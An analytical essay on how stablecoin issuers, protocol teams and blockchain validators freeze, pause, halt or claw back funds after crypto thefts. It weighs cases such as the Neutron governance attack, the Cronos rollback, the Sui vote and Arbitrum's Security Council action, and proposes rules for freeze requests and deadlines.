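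### Waiting for a court or acting at once

Circle's usual rule was to freeze tokens only when the law required it. Tether reserves the right to freeze tokens at its own discretion, and it has frozen $4.2 billion over links to illicit activity, according to CryptoSlate.

After the Drift theft, critics attacked Circle for not freezing the stolen funds, and The Defiant ran the headline "Circle Stood Down While $230M Walked Out the Door". Tether used the contrast to its advantage. Kubinec (2026) reports in *Tether extends $127.5 million in funding to crypto platform Drift* that Tether offered Drift money while Circle was being blamed. Six months later, Circle froze USDC stolen from Binance within an hour of the main transfers. Circle may not have abandoned its rule entirely, since it acted with law enforcement, but a request from investigators is much easier to obtain than a judge's order.

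Tether's critics say it freezes tokens inconsistently. Weeks and Kharif report that it has sometimes let tokens be moved out of reach and at other times held them indefinitely, and customers told them that it sometimes charges a fee to return frozen money. In 2022, Tether took a position close to Circle's later one when it refused to block addresses belonging to Tornado Cash, a service under US sanctions, without an instruction from law enforcement.

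The best argument for waiting for a court order is that an issuer cannot judge most disputes. A claim of theft may come from a business partner in a quarrel over a contract, or from a government that wants to stop donations to its opponents. A court requires evidence under oath, and in many countries it can make the applicant pay for a wrongful freeze. The holder also learns who made the decision and how to challenge it. An issuer that acts on its own judgement offers little of this protection, and each freeze it grants makes the next request harder to refuse.

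The argument for freezing funds immediately is that a wrongful freeze does less harm than a delay. If Circle had wrongly blocked the $823 million and released it after three days, the owner would have lost about $270,000 in interest at 4% a year, or 0.03% of the money. If it had waited three days for an order, the thieves could have sold nearly all of it. On interest alone, a three-day freeze makes sense even if only one request in a hundred is genuine. Interest understates the harm to someone who needs the money for wages or a mortgage payment, but the gap is large enough to allow for that.

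By the same calculation, a long freeze without an order is harder to justify. A year's freeze costs the owner 4% in interest and probably much more in missed payments, and by then the issuer has had ample time to get an order. Tether's approach is therefore better for the first few days, and Circle's old rule after that.

An issuer also has a reason to prolong a freeze, because it invests the reserves behind its tokens and keeps the interest, even on tokens that nobody can redeem. At 4% a year, the reserves behind $2.6 billion of frozen stablecoins earn about $285,000 a day. In *Crypto*, an essay on these freezes, the economist Santi (2026) calls the arrangement private justice without a judge or a deadline. An issuer could answer part of this criticism by setting the interest aside for whoever turns out to own the money.

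### Freezes that have nothing to do with theft

Issuers justify their power to freeze assets as a way to stop thieves, but they can also use it for other purposes. In January 2026, Tether froze about $182 million of USDT that press reports linked to Venezuela's state oil company, which is under US sanctions. There was no theft victim to repay. Flament, a commentator who used to work in the industry, cites Venezuela and Iran as countries that learned from experience that stablecoins can be frozen.

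Whether this is misuse depends partly on one's view of the sanctions. Companies that want to do business in the United States have to comply with them, and a person on the US sanctions list can at least petition to be removed. But an issuer may block an unlisted address because a tracing firm connects it to a sanctioned company. An employee or supplier who took payment in USDT could then lose access to the money without being a target of the sanctions.

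World Liberty Financial's treatment of Justin Sun is a clearer warning about conflicts of interest. Sun, the founder of the Tron blockchain, was one of the largest investors in the company's WLFI token. In September 2025 he moved some of his tokens, and the company blocked his address. It said it intervened only to protect users, while Sun denied selling and demanded the tokens back. Whoever was right, the company had a stake in the result because it also held WLFI, and a large sale by Sun could have lowered the price. An issuer of dollar tokens has less to gain from such a freeze, since the price should stay at a dollar whoever sells. A company in World Liberty's position should let an outside party decide whether to freeze tokens.

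### Holders whose money issuers freeze by mistake

After the Binance theft, issuers froze some wallets that did not belong to the thieves, as Daodu (2026) points out in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*. Some such freezes are sensible. World Liberty, for example, kept the USD1 left in Binance's own compromised wallet from the thieves by blocking it. Others could freeze the funds of a trader who sold ether to the thieves in good faith and received stolen USDT in return.

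The risk of blocking innocent people's addresses grows as stolen money spreads. Elliptic had traced the proceeds through more than 27,000 wallets and 90,000 transactions by November 20. If issuers blocked every address that had ever received some of the money, a thief could sabotage the response by sending a few stolen dollars each to thousands of strangers.

The first identification may also be wrong. On the night of the theft, White (2026), in *Attacker gets away with up to $3 billion from Binance*, doubted the tracing firm Arkham's attribution of about $1.4 billion in bitcoin to the thieves. Elliptic later confirmed that they had taken 18,270 bitcoin, then worth about that much, directly from Binance. Her caution was still reasonable, because an exchange moves its own money between its wallets all day and an outsider can mistake a routine transfer for a theft.

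A holder who objects to a freeze can write to the issuer, ask the agency behind the request to withdraw it, or sue. None of these is quick. Most holders bought their tokens on an exchange and have never dealt with the issuer. Police may not discuss an open case, and the holder may have to sue in another country and pay a lawyer more than the frozen tokens are worth. Someone who needs the $3,000 in a blocked wallet for rent has a right to complain but no practical way to get the money back in time.

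For an appeal to work, the holder would need to see a case number and the reason for the freeze as soon as it takes effect. A person who played no part in the original decision should review the appeal within a few days. Holders who received stolen tokens in an ordinary sale could show an invoice or a trading record, and the issuer could let them move the undisputed part of their balance to a new address. Since the contract can only block or unblock a whole address, the issuer would need a binding agreement on what happens to the disputed part before unblocking it.

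### What a freeze request should contain

SEAL's template for reporting an attack is a good start, but an issuer about to block somebody's money needs more. A request should include:

- the token, the blockchain and the full address, as text that the issuer can copy
- the transactions that connect the theft to the address, with amounts and times in UTC
- a statement from the owner that nobody authorised the transfers, or an explanation of why the owner can't yet be reached
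- the type of address, and in particular whether it belongs to an exchange or a pool that holds other people's money
- the name of the person asking, a number to call back, and a police case number if there is one
- the length of the freeze requested, and who will apply for a legal order

Small victims should be able to use the same form. In July 2025, Tether froze $85,877 after a user reported a hacked Binance account (Grant, 2025), but law enforcement had identified the illegal activity first. If the outsider had converted the furniture maker's stolen payment to USDT on a Friday evening, the owner of the business would probably not have known whom to ask for a freeze.

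Two people at the issuer should check the request before blocking anything, so that the issuer never relies only on the requester's word about the address. One can confirm the transactions on the public ledger, which takes a few minutes. The other should call the victim on a number the two companies exchanged earlier. If the victim doesn't answer, the issuer can still act on strong public evidence, as Tether may have done at 21:01, but it should then ask an independent tracing firm for a second opinion within hours.

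No common deadline exists for ending a freeze without a legal order. The Binance case suggests one that isn't too short. Binance had a large legal budget and still obtained its worldwide order only 20 days after the theft. A 14-day limit might have released the money to the thieves. A reasonable schedule would be:

| Evidence | How long the freeze can last |
|---|---|
| A credible alert and matching transactions | 24 hours |
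| A signed statement from the victim | 72 hours from the first block |
| A written request from police or prosecutors with a case number | 30 days from the first block |
| A court order or other binding legal order | As long as the order provides |

The intervals are a matter of judgement, and a smaller victim might need longer than 30 days to obtain a court order. Police could ask for one extension if they had already applied to a court. The issuer should warn the victim well before each deadline, because a thief can write a program that moves the money as soon as the freeze ends.

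Today an issuer normally has to unblock an address by hand, so a forgotten freeze stays in place. A new contract could store an expiry time with each blocked address and ignore the entry after that time. The issuer would then have to act to keep the money frozen.

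## Pausing a protocol or halting a network

No issuer can freeze ether, but someone may be able to stop the smart contract that holds it or the network it moves on. Either measure works on any kind of coin and affects many more people than freezing one address.

### How a pause function works

A smart contract runs as written, so its programmers have to include a way to pause it before anyone needs one. They usually add a stored true-or-false value. Every function they may want to stop, such as borrowing or withdrawing, checks this value first. If the contract is paused, the transaction fails and nobody's balance changes. A separate function switches the value, and only a particular address, often a multisig, can call it.

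One keyholder drafts the pause transaction, others check and sign it, and someone submits it. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so most of the delay comes from finding the keyholders. Pending transactions are often public, so a thief who sees the pause can pay a higher fee to make one more withdrawal before it takes effect. Responders can avoid this by sending the pause privately to the companies that assemble blocks.

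A pause stops only the functions that check whether the protocol is paused. A lending protocol with a single switch has to stop repayments along with borrowing, whereas separate switches let it stop either one alone. A protocol that runs on several networks needs a separate pause transaction on each.

Radiant Capital, a lending protocol, had one council that could pause its markets, so it did not have to assemble a different group of signers for each network. In October 2024, the council paused the markets on three networks. Attackers had infected developers' computers with malware that displayed an ordinary transaction while the developers' wallets signed a different one. The signatures gave the attackers control of Radiant's markets on two networks, from which they took about $50 million. A pause does little to protect a market that attackers already control, because a contract's new owner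 may be able to replace the code that checks for the pause.

### Balancer's pause windows

Version 2 of Balancer, a protocol for trading tokens from shared pools, gave each pool a pause window, a period after the pool's creation during which Balancer could pause it. After the window closed, nobody could pause the pool, so depositors no longer had to trust whoever controlled pausing.

On November 3, 2025, attackers began to drain one type of Balancer pool through a rounding error. Elem and Talmon report that the newest of these pools were paused automatically because their pause windows were still open, and the money in them was safe. Many older pools had the same flaw, but their pause windows had expired and the attackers emptied them. The Block's *Berachain halts network to conduct emergency hard fork* (2025) put the losses at about $128 million across Balancer and other protocols that had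 copied its code. The article also cited an early analysis that attributed the attack to a faulty permission check. The automatic pause worked despite the uncertainty about the cause, since a contract can be stopped without a correct diagnosis.

One of the copies ran on Berachain, which is why its validators halted the chain.

The pause windows were set to expire because older code is safer on average, since more people have had time to find its flaws. But these pools had run for years with the flaw in place, and they still held a great deal of money when their windows closed. If expiry had also depended on how much money a pool held, the power to pause would have remained available where it was most valuable.

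### How validators stop and restart a chain

On the Cosmos Hub, a blockchain, a new block needs signatures from validators with more than two-thirds of the staked coins. Any two groups of that size share more than a third of the stake. Two conflicting blocks could therefore both get enough signatures only if validators with more than a third of the stake signed both, which honest validators don't do.

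The same rule lets a minority stop the chain. If validators with 40% of the stake switch off their machines, the other 60% can't produce a block. Validators agree in a group chat or by phone, then shut down their software or set it to stop at a chosen block. They don't have to call a special function or hold a formal vote.

Restarting is harder because it takes more than two-thirds. The validators also have to run compatible software and start from the same state (the record of who owns what), or their machines will calculate different results for the next block and fail to agree on it. They can check that their records match by comparing hashes of them. A faulty upgrade stopped the Cosmos Hub for about four hours in June 2024. CryptoSlate's *Major v17 update causes 4-hour Cosmos Hub downtime, ATOM token stable* quoted the network's team asking more validators to install the repair. The 55%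 who already had it were not enough to restart the network.

Validators also have a financial reason to be careful. Many networks confiscate part of a validator's stake if it signs two conflicting blocks, which can happen by accident in a hurried restart. In Blockworks' *Cosmos governance considers penalizing validators for Neutron standstill*, Neutron's founder Avril Dutheil said that validators tend to value their own stake more than helping another chain launch or restart.

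In August 2026, the blockchain MANTRA told validators to stay offline until it announced the restart. According to COIN360, MANTRA first saved a full copy of the blockchain's state, then prepared a software fix and began testing it on a test network.

Some networks are much harder to halt. If half of Bitcoin's computing power disappeared, blocks would keep coming, but more slowly. Ethereum also keeps producing blocks when more than a third of its validators are offline, although it can't finalize those blocks.

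### The Neutron attack

Neutron is a blockchain that exchanges tokens with the Cosmos Hub. In June 2026 it entered a maintenance phase, but two applications on it, the trading protocol Astroport and the staking service Drop, still held money. Holders of Neutron's token, NTRN, could vote to change who controlled these applications.

In September, the attacker used a proposal titled "AI Agent Takeover" to take control of both applications. Despite the proposal's title, the attack needed only enough votes. The proposal was on an expedited schedule, and Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026) reports that the attacker staked the decisive tokens 12 minutes before voting closed. Those tokens had cost $20,199. White, in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*, puts the assets in the two applications at $9.5 million.

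Once the proposal passed, the attacker drained the contracts and began moving the money to other networks. Toon (2026), in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*, gives enough detail to account for nearly all of it:

| Where the money was | Approximate amount | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutron | $5 million | Trapped when Neutron paused |
| Cosmos Hub | $2.2 million in ATOM | Trapped when the Hub halted |
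| THORChain | $0.3 million | In an unfinished swap, due to return to the attacker's Hub address at the restart |
| Ethereum | $1.8 million | Escaped |

The attacker had moved some of the proceeds to the Hub, though the theft did not involve the Hub's own software. On September 22, the Hub's validators stopped producing blocks. They restarted at 12:00 UTC the next day, after an outage of 24 hours and 48 minutes. They also agreed to move the attacker's ATOM to a multisig controlled by several companies that run validators.

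White reports that they moved about 1.73 million ATOM, while Whale Alert reports 1.23 million and Toon 1.2 million. The lower figure fits better because, at the price Toon's figures imply, another 500,000 ATOM would add about $0.9 million and raise the table's total above what the applications held.

Stopping Neutron saved about twice as much as stopping the Hub, and it disrupted a network that was already winding down. Halting the Hub was less clearly justified, because all Hub users lost a day of access to save about $2.5 million for users of another chain. Even after both measures, the attacker kept about 89 times what the votes had cost, so the prospect of a halt is unlikely to deter the next attempt.

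### When the vote itself is under attack

The Neutron attacker didn't need to steal a key, because the network treated the proposal as a legitimate decision by its token holders. The votes cost about 0.2% of the money those votes controlled. Community votes are an attractive check on small groups with emergency powers, but they offer little protection if anyone can buy a majority so cheaply.

The $182 million theft from Beanstalk in 2022 worked in much the same way, except that the attacker borrowed the votes. A flash loan supplied enough tokens to pass a proposal and carry it out in one transaction. Ion (2026), a researcher at the company Blockful, says in the talk *Governance as an Attack Vector* that such attacks have become more common over the last few years because protocols neglect the security of their voting.

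A network can count only tokens that voters held before the proposal appeared. That would have excluded votes from tokens bought 12 minutes before the deadline, but not from tokens an attacker bought before making the proposal. A network can also delay the effect of a vote to give users time to withdraw, but this delays urgent repairs too, as happened at Compound. A council that can cancel proposals but not make them would leave repairs unaffected, though it would give a few people a veto.

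Fast votes need stricter limits. Both Neutron and Beanstalk had a fast voting procedure, and both attackers used it to take assets. A fast vote that could only pause something would have been much less useful to them, and transfers of ownership can wait for the ordinary schedule.

Neutron also resembles Balancer in that protection had weakened while deposits remained. Balancer's pools still held money after the power to pause them had ended, and Neutron's applications still depended on a token that had become very cheap. Before a network goes into maintenance, its developers should either ask depositors to withdraw or remove the voters' power over whatever remains.

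### BNB Chain, Cronos and Initia

Three other halts show how much the result depends on what the attacker has managed to move before validators act.

| Network | At risk | Escaped | Length of halt | Who was shut out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNB Chain, October 2022 | $570 million | About $100 million | About 8 hours | Everyone using the chain |
| Cronos, August 2026 | $120.4 million | $9.19 million | About 9 hours | Everyone using the chain; some also had completed transactions undone |
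| Initia, October 2026 | Initia gave no total | About $2.7 million | Unclear, but less than 17 days | Everyone using the main network and its rollups |

The BNB Chain attacker exploited a bridge to create two million new BNB, the network's coin. The developers contacted validators one by one, and only 26 were active. When the chain restarted, its software blocked transactions from a list of the attacker's addresses, so most of the new coins stayed where they were.

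On Cronos, the attacker drove up the price of a thinly traded token and used it as collateral to borrow from the lending protocol Tectonic. The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026) reports that the team noticed the attack after about 36 minutes. The validators then took more than an hour to halt the chain. Pausing Tectonic at that point could only have prevented more borrowing, whereas halting the chain could also stop the attacker from moving what the protocol had already lent.

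The validators also restored the chain to its last block before the attack, which erased one hour and 54 minutes of everyone's transactions. Blocks resumed about 11 hours after the attack began, so the halt lasted about nine hours. White, in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft*, reports a halt of almost 24 hours and a theft of more than $75 million, but Cronos's later account is probably more reliable on both figures.

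The Initia attacker exploited a flaw that let them create unbacked tokens. Stone (2026) reports in *Initia Froze Its Whole Network After a $2.6 Million Exploit* that the network halted at 15:41 UTC on October 23. The exchanges Upbit and KuCoin suspended deposits and withdrawals of Initia's coin. EconoTimes' *Initia Ties $2.7 Million Exploit to MoveVM Script-Cache Flaw* (2026) reports that the attacker had already exchanged the money on Ethereum for about 1,136 ether.

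The BNB and Cronos halts were less successful than they look in the table. About 18% of the amount at risk escaped from BNB Chain and 7.6% from Cronos, but both attackers would have struggled to cash out the rest at full value. Two million BNB sold all at once would have brought in much less than $570 million. The halts still prevented large losses, but probably smaller ones than the amount at risk minus the amount that escaped.

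A limit on how much can leave a network per hour could reduce the need for halts, since it works without anyone having to step in. It would delay some honest users with large transfers, but a halt delays everyone. EconoTimes' *Hydration Plans to Reopen EVM Deposits and Transfers in Stages* (2026) describes how the Hydration protocol used money protected by such a limiter to repay lenders after an attack.

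### A halt before anyone attacks

On November 30, 2026, validators halted the Cosmos Hub again, this time to repair a flaw that nobody had exploited. According to CoinLab's *Cosmos Hub validators halt chain to patch a vulnerability* (2026), the Hub announced the halt at about 23:00 UTC and planned to restart at 11:00 the next morning, once validators with 67% of the voting power had installed the new software. The exchange Gemini suspended ATOM deposits and withdrawals, and Kraken, another exchange, warned customers of delays.

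Twelve hours is a long interruption for an attack that hasn't happened. But publishing a repair can reveal the flaw, because attackers can compare the new code with the old. In August, Cosmos Labs, which maintains software that several blockchains use, released a repair without a security warning. Six days later, it advised the chains to halt, but attackers had already drained three of them, according to The Defiant's *Cosmos Labs Urges EVM Chains To Halt*. KiiChain, one of the three, blames its loss of 148 million tokens on the repair being released before the advice to halt. Cosmos Labs could only recommend a halt, because each chain's validators had to carry it out.

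Concordium, another blockchain, repaired a flaw without stopping. Its *Testnet Incident Report* describes how Concordium distributed new software to validators in stages after a researcher reported the problem on April 29. By early on May 1, validators with more than a third of the stake had installed it, and by the next afternoon the share was 70%. Once the share passed a third, the remaining validators could no longer gather two-thirds of the stake behind a block that exploited the flaw, so an attempt might have stalled the chain but couldn't have succeeded.

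A quiet repair is better for users than a halt if it stays secret until it is finished. Concordium's repair took 36 hours, and every validator operator who received the software during that time could have leaked the secret. A halt is easier to justify when many people already know about the flaw or when an attacker could use it to take most of the network's assets.

### Does the power to halt make a chain centralised?

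After the Cronos halt, critics argued that a network that can stop on request isn't really decentralised. White points out that Cronos has relatively few validators and that many belong to Crypto.com, the exchange that launched it. Some critics also objected to stopping every application over a flaw in one.

Defenders of halts reply that validators always have the power to halt a network. On a network with a two-thirds rule, validators with a third of the stake can do so by ceasing to sign, with or without an emergency plan. Software can't prevent this because it can't force a validator to keep its machine on, so a network that has never halted is just as exposed.

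The reply is right about halts, but it doesn't address how many people have to agree. If one company holds a third of the stake, a court order, a dishonest executive or an intruder may be enough to stop the chain. If the same third belongs to 20 unrelated companies, a halt is good evidence that many people thought it necessary. Critics would do better to count the independent parties behind a halt than to object to halting in general.

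The reply also applies only to validators refusing to sign. The Cronos validators erased almost two hours of transactions, and the Cosmos Hub validators moved a holder's coins. Both actions required validators with more than two-thirds of the stake to run altered software. Somebody who accepts that validators can stop work may reasonably object to them changing balances. Cronos called its choice "a hard decision" between the finality users expect and the money at risk.

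Daodu (2026) argues in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit* that Bitcoin and Ethereum couldn't have been rewound in the same way. Ethereum did reverse a theft in 2016, but only after weeks of public argument. The networks seem to differ less in whether people can intervene than in how many must agree and how quickly they can do so.

### Harm to people who had nothing to do with the attack

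A halt of a few hours is a nuisance for most users, but it can be expensive for borrowers. Suppose someone has borrowed $7,000 against tokens worth $10,000, and the lender can sell the tokens if the loan exceeds 80% of their value. During a halt, the price of the tokens falls 15% on exchanges elsewhere. They are now worth $8,500, which supports a loan of only $6,800.

The borrower could repay $200 and keep the collateral if the network were running, but can only wait while it is halted. When the chain restarts, automated traders compete to repay part of the loan and take collateral at a discount, and they are faster than most people. If one of them repays half the loan and receives collateral worth 5% more than the payment, the borrower loses $175 because they could not repay $200 in time.

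Lenders can lose too. If the price had fallen 40%, the collateral would have been worth $6,000 against a loan of $7,000, and nobody could have sold it while the price was falling.

A protocol can give borrowers a grace period after a restart to repay or add collateral before anyone can seize it. Aave has built this into its lending markets. Lenders can lose money if prices keep dropping during the grace period, so it should be short. The protocol needs to have the rule in place beforehand, since it can't change its contracts while the network is down.

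During a halt, a customer whose ATOM is already at an exchange can usually still sell it there, while someone who holds it in their own wallet can't send it anywhere. Fraudsters also exploit halts. Stone warned Initia's users about fake sites offering compensation or asking them to move their tokens before the restart. A halted network can't process transfers, so any request to sign one is likely to be an attempt to steal coins on another network.

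### Checks before reopening

Initia's restart is a warning to other networks because a second attack followed it. On November 9, less than three weeks after the first halt, an attacker sent about $3.27 million to an address they controlled, more than the first attacker had taken. EconoTimes' *Initia Has No Restoration Timeline as $2.16 Million Stays on Paused Network* (2026) reports that the main network was paused again and had no reopening date as of November 12. The planned repairs include new checks on transfers between blockchains, which suggests that the second attacker used a different weakness, and that a review before the first restart would have had to look beyond the flaw that caused the first halt.

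The attacker's access is a separate problem from the flaw. After an attack, Shib, the project behind the Shibarium network, replaced all its validators' signing keys and moved control of more than 100 contracts to new wallets that require approval from several people. An outside security firm reviewed the changes, and the team rehearsed them on test networks. On Neutron, the attacker's access consisted of votes, so reopening the network with those votes intact would allow the attacker to make another proposal.

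Exchanges and bridges need to know when the network will restart and which transactions will count. Suppose a customer deposited $1,000 at an exchange during the period Cronos later erased. The restored blockchain would show the $1,000 back in the customer's wallet, while the exchange's database would still credit the customer with it. Cronos was still working through its records with exchanges and bridges eight days after the attack. When Flow considered erasing transactions in December 2025, bridge operators objected to the risk of doubled balances, according to Particle.news' *Flow Abandons Rollback After $3.9M Exploit, Starts Phased Recovery*. Flow kept its legitimate history and first restarted the network in read-only mode for testing.

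Finally, responders have to decide what to reopen first. Hydration planned to restore its functions in phases, with lower limits while it watched for trouble. For a lending protocol, a sensible order would be to update the prices it relies on, then allow repayments and extra collateral, and only later permit new loans and forced sales. Bridges to other networks should reopen last and with low limits, because the stolen money left through them in all four thefts.

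## Taking assets back and returning them

When a halted network restarts, the stolen coins are still at the thief's address. A freeze can keep them there indefinitely, but the victims get nothing back until somebody moves the coins without the thief's signature.

Such a clawback is a more serious step than a freeze. People who hold coins on a blockchain rely on the rule that only the keyholder can move them, and a clawback lets someone else move them. Responders also have to decide who owns the coins. They can freeze an address on reasonable suspicion, because the balance will still be there if they are wrong. Before they empty it, they need to be right about the theft and about who should receive the money, since the recipient may have spent it by the time anyone objects.

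Tether can reissue its own tokens, but taking back ether means changing the network's software or a contract the network depends on. In most of the main cases, one group quickly stopped the funds from moving, and a different or larger group decided where they should go.

| Network | Assets | What first kept the money in place | Who decides where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum, 2016 | 3.6 million stolen ether | A waiting period in the fund's own rules | Ethereum's operators, after a poll of ether holders |
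| Sui, 2025 | $162 million | Validators, without a vote | Validators, by a vote |
| Gnosis Chain, 2025 | $9.4 million | Validators | A governance vote, then the operators |
| Arbitrum, April 2026 | 30,766 ether | The Security Council | Token holders and a New York court |
| Arbitrum, October 2026 | 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB | The Security Council | Token holders and an Abu Dhabi court |

### The DAO fork

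The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. It raised about $150 million in 2016 from people who would vote on what to finance. The contract paid out withdrawals before reducing the holder's balance, and on June 17 an attacker used this flaw to repeat the same withdrawal many times. The law firm Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026) puts the loss at about 3.6 million ether, which was roughly a third of the fund and worth $50–60 million at the time.

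Ethereum had time to respond because the withdrawn money had to stay in an offshoot of the fund for 27 days, and paying it out after that required a proposal with its own waiting period. Developers first planned a freeze, in which the miners who then ordered Ethereum's transactions would refuse any that took money out of The DAO or its offshoots. In late June, researchers noticed that an attacker could overload miners with transactions that took a lot of computation to reject and paid no fee. The developers dropped the freeze, so their remaining options were to claw the money back or do nothing.

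On July 15, Jeffrey Wilcke, who led work on Ethereum's most widely used software, presented the choice on the Ethereum Foundation's blog. He wrote that no decision was the right one and that the foundation could not decide for the community. A poll weighted by ether holdings would set the software's default, which each operator could override. Holders of about 87% of the ether in the poll voted for the change, but the poll represented only about 5.5% of all ether.

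Five days later, the new software moved about 12 million ether out of The DAO and its offshoots into a contract where token holders could exchange 100 tokens for one ether. The software changed the balances at an agreed block, without anyone signing a transaction. Unlike the Cronos rollback, it left everyone else's transactions in place.

About 85% of miners switched to the new software. A minority kept the old chain going as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the 3.6 million coins. In a declaration of independence, its supporters promised to continue the original blockchain free from censorship and third-party interference. They were insisting on Ethereum's advertised promise that programs would run exactly as written.

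Supporters of the fork had a stronger argument in the operators' choice than in the poll, because far too few ether holders voted for the result to be representative. Every operator had to decide which software to run, and those who objected could leave with their coins, since anyone with ten ether before the split had ten on each chain afterwards. The objectors were still right that Ethereum had broken its promise. They could keep using a chain that had not reversed the transactions, although far fewer people have used it.

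### The vote on Sui

On May 22, 2025, an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange protocol on the Sui blockchain. According to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*, about $61 million reached Ethereum before Sui's validators intervened. The validators added the attacker's two accounts to a list of addresses whose transactions their software refuses, so the attacker still had the keys to the remaining $162 million but could no longer move it.

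Nobody had voted on the freeze. Cetus then asked for a vote on taking the money back, and the Sui Foundation, which supports the network's development, organised it under these rules:

- Validators voted yes, no or abstain, in proportion to their stake, and could not change a vote.
- The foundation's own stake did not count.
- Validators with more than half the stake had to vote yes or no, and yes had to beat no.
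- Voting could last seven days, but could end after two if the remaining votes couldn't overturn a yes.

Under these rules, slightly more than a quarter of the stake could have approved the transfer, if just over half had voted and split almost evenly. Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes, and the vote ended early, on May 29. People who had staked coins with a validator could influence the result only by moving them to a validator they agreed with, and the early finish left them about two days to do so.

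The software change allowed one chosen address to act as each of the attacker's two accounts, for one transaction per account, and could not be used to take money from any other account. The software identified each transaction by its hash, so altering the amount or the recipient would have made the transaction invalid.

The money went to a multisig wallet that requires four of six keys. Cetus, the security firm OtterSec and the Sui Foundation each hold two. Cetus proposes payments, OtterSec checks them against the published repayment plan, and the foundation signs only if another signer can't, so an ordinary payment needs both Cetus and OtterSec. Cetus and the foundation could still approve a payment without OtterSec, and only the foundation's promise to sign as a backup prevents this.

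Cetus planned to rebuild its records, work out what each pool was missing, and convert the recovered tokens back into the original mix. Its reserves and a loan from the foundation would cover the $61 million that had not been recovered. When Cetus reopened in June, it still owed some depositors money and compensated them partly in its own token, whose value depended on Cetus's recovery.

The foundation was organiser, lender and keyholder. A lender has an interest in money returning to its borrower, so the foundation was right to exclude its own stake from the vote, though with 90.9% in favour this did not change the result. A more serious gap is that nobody voted on the freeze. The vote covered only the transfer, so a "no" would have left the money frozen.

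The investor Aryan Sheikhalian called this approach "freeze first, govern later" in an interview for Jakobson's *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*. He accepted that the validators had reached a genuine consensus, but worried that they might become judges of last resort in later, less obvious cases. He would also have viewed their actions differently if a government had requested them. A vote before the freeze was hardly practical, since the attacker had already moved $61 million. Sui could have asked voters to confirm the freeze afterwards and, if they refused, returned the money to the attacker's control.

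### Operators that didn't upgrade on Gnosis Chain

The attack on Balancer's pools in November 2025 also reached Gnosis Chain. HODL FM reports that validators quickly adopted software that refused transactions from the attacker's address, and that this locked about $9.4 million. A change like this only adds a restriction, so operators on the old software can still follow the chain.

Returning the money needed a different kind of change because it meant making a transfer without the owner's signature. The old software would reject the block containing that transfer and every block built on top of it, so after a governance vote approved the recovery, every operator had to upgrade by 16:11 UTC on December 22.

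According to Yellow's *Gnosis Chain Hard Fork Recovers $9.4M From November Balancer Exploit*, operators that missed the deadline faced penalties ranging from suspended rewards to the loss of some of their stake. Crypto News Navigator reports that Philippe Schommers, Gnosis's head of infrastructure, had warned operators of this earlier in the month. Machines that had not been upgraded would have stopped agreeing with the majority about new blocks, and the network treats such validators as absent. An operator that was only late could upgrade and start earning rewards again. It is unclear how many operators were penalized.

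An operator that objected on principle could refuse the upgrade, but this was a much weaker option than it had been for Ethereum's miners in 2016. Many of the tokens on Gnosis Chain, including its main currency, are claims on assets locked on Ethereum, and the bridges that hold those assets would redeem claims from only one version of the chain. If anyone had kept the old version running, those tokens would have been unbacked on it.

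### Arbitrum's Security Council

Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, can move assets without its operators having to install anything. Holders of its token, ARB, elect a Security Council of 12 members, and any nine of them can replace Arbitrum's core contracts immediately. The council usually repairs Arbitrum's own software. In May 2026 it fixed a flaw in the network's governance contracts, nearly three days after the Arbitrum Foundation told it about the flaw.

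They used the same power in April to take ether from attackers. Kelp DAO issues rsETH, a token that represents staked ether. On April 18, the attackers sent a false message to the bridge that carries rsETH between networks. The bridge needed only one verifier to approve the message, and it released 116,500 unbacked rsETH, worth about $292 million. The attackers used most of it as collateral at Aave and other lenders to borrow about $236 million in ether. Of this, 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, ended up at an address on Arbitrum.

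The council's method relied on a contract called the Inbox, through which Ethereum sends messages to Arbitrum. The Inbox labels each message with its sender, and Arbitrum trusts the label. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes three steps, which the council carried out in one indivisible transaction:

1. It replaced the Inbox with a version that could label a message with any sender.
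2. It sent a message, labelled as coming from the attackers' address, that transferred the ether to an address nobody controls.
3. It restored the original Inbox.

This happened at 03:26 UTC on April 21, more than two days after the theft. One council member described countless hours of technical, ethical and political debate beforehand, and law enforcement contributed. The delay would have been disastrous if the attackers had moved the ether in the meantime.

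The council called this a freeze, and in effect it was, because the ether could not move until token holders voted to release it. But the holder no longer had the ether, so lifting the freeze would not have been enough to return it to an innocent owner. That owner would have needed a token-holder vote, which takes about seven weeks.

The Sui software could move money from only two accounts. The Arbitrum Inbox could have impersonated anybody for one transaction, and nothing technical prevents nine council members from installing the same function again. The limits are in Arbitrum's constitution, which lets the council act immediately only in security emergencies. For routine upgrades and maintenance, the council has to use a procedure that takes at least 18 days.

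The constitution does seem to restrain the council. When Aave users complained about the seven weeks, one option was for the council to release the ether itself. A council member, posting as an ordinary voter, strongly opposed this because a slow repayment isn't a security emergency. But this restraint depends on the members' character as much as on the rule. On the foundation's forum, even people who praised the rescue asked the council to publish the circumstances in which it would do this again, who could request it, and what it would disclose afterwards.

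### Competing claims to the Kelp ether

Two groups claimed the 30,766 ether. The first was the victims of the theft, who disagreed about how to share it. Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP*, proposed using it to restore the backing of rsETH for everyone. Some delegates, who vote on behalf of ARB holders, wanted users on Arbitrum repaid in full first. They argued that Arbitrum's own council had saved the money and that no one had done the same for victims on other networks.

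Suppose the total shortfall was 76,000 ether and users on Arbitrum had lost 20,000 of it. Repaying them in full first would leave about 10,800 ether for everyone else, or 19% of those users' losses. Sharing in proportion to losses would repay everyone about 40%.

Equal sharing seems fairer. The victims all lost money through the same false message, and the attackers chose where the money went. If location decided who got paid, a thief could choose which victims recovered. Several delegates supported equal treatment, arguing that the ether had never belonged to Arbitrum. Priority for local users gives a network more reason to attempt a rescue, but Arbitrum's council had acted without any such promise.

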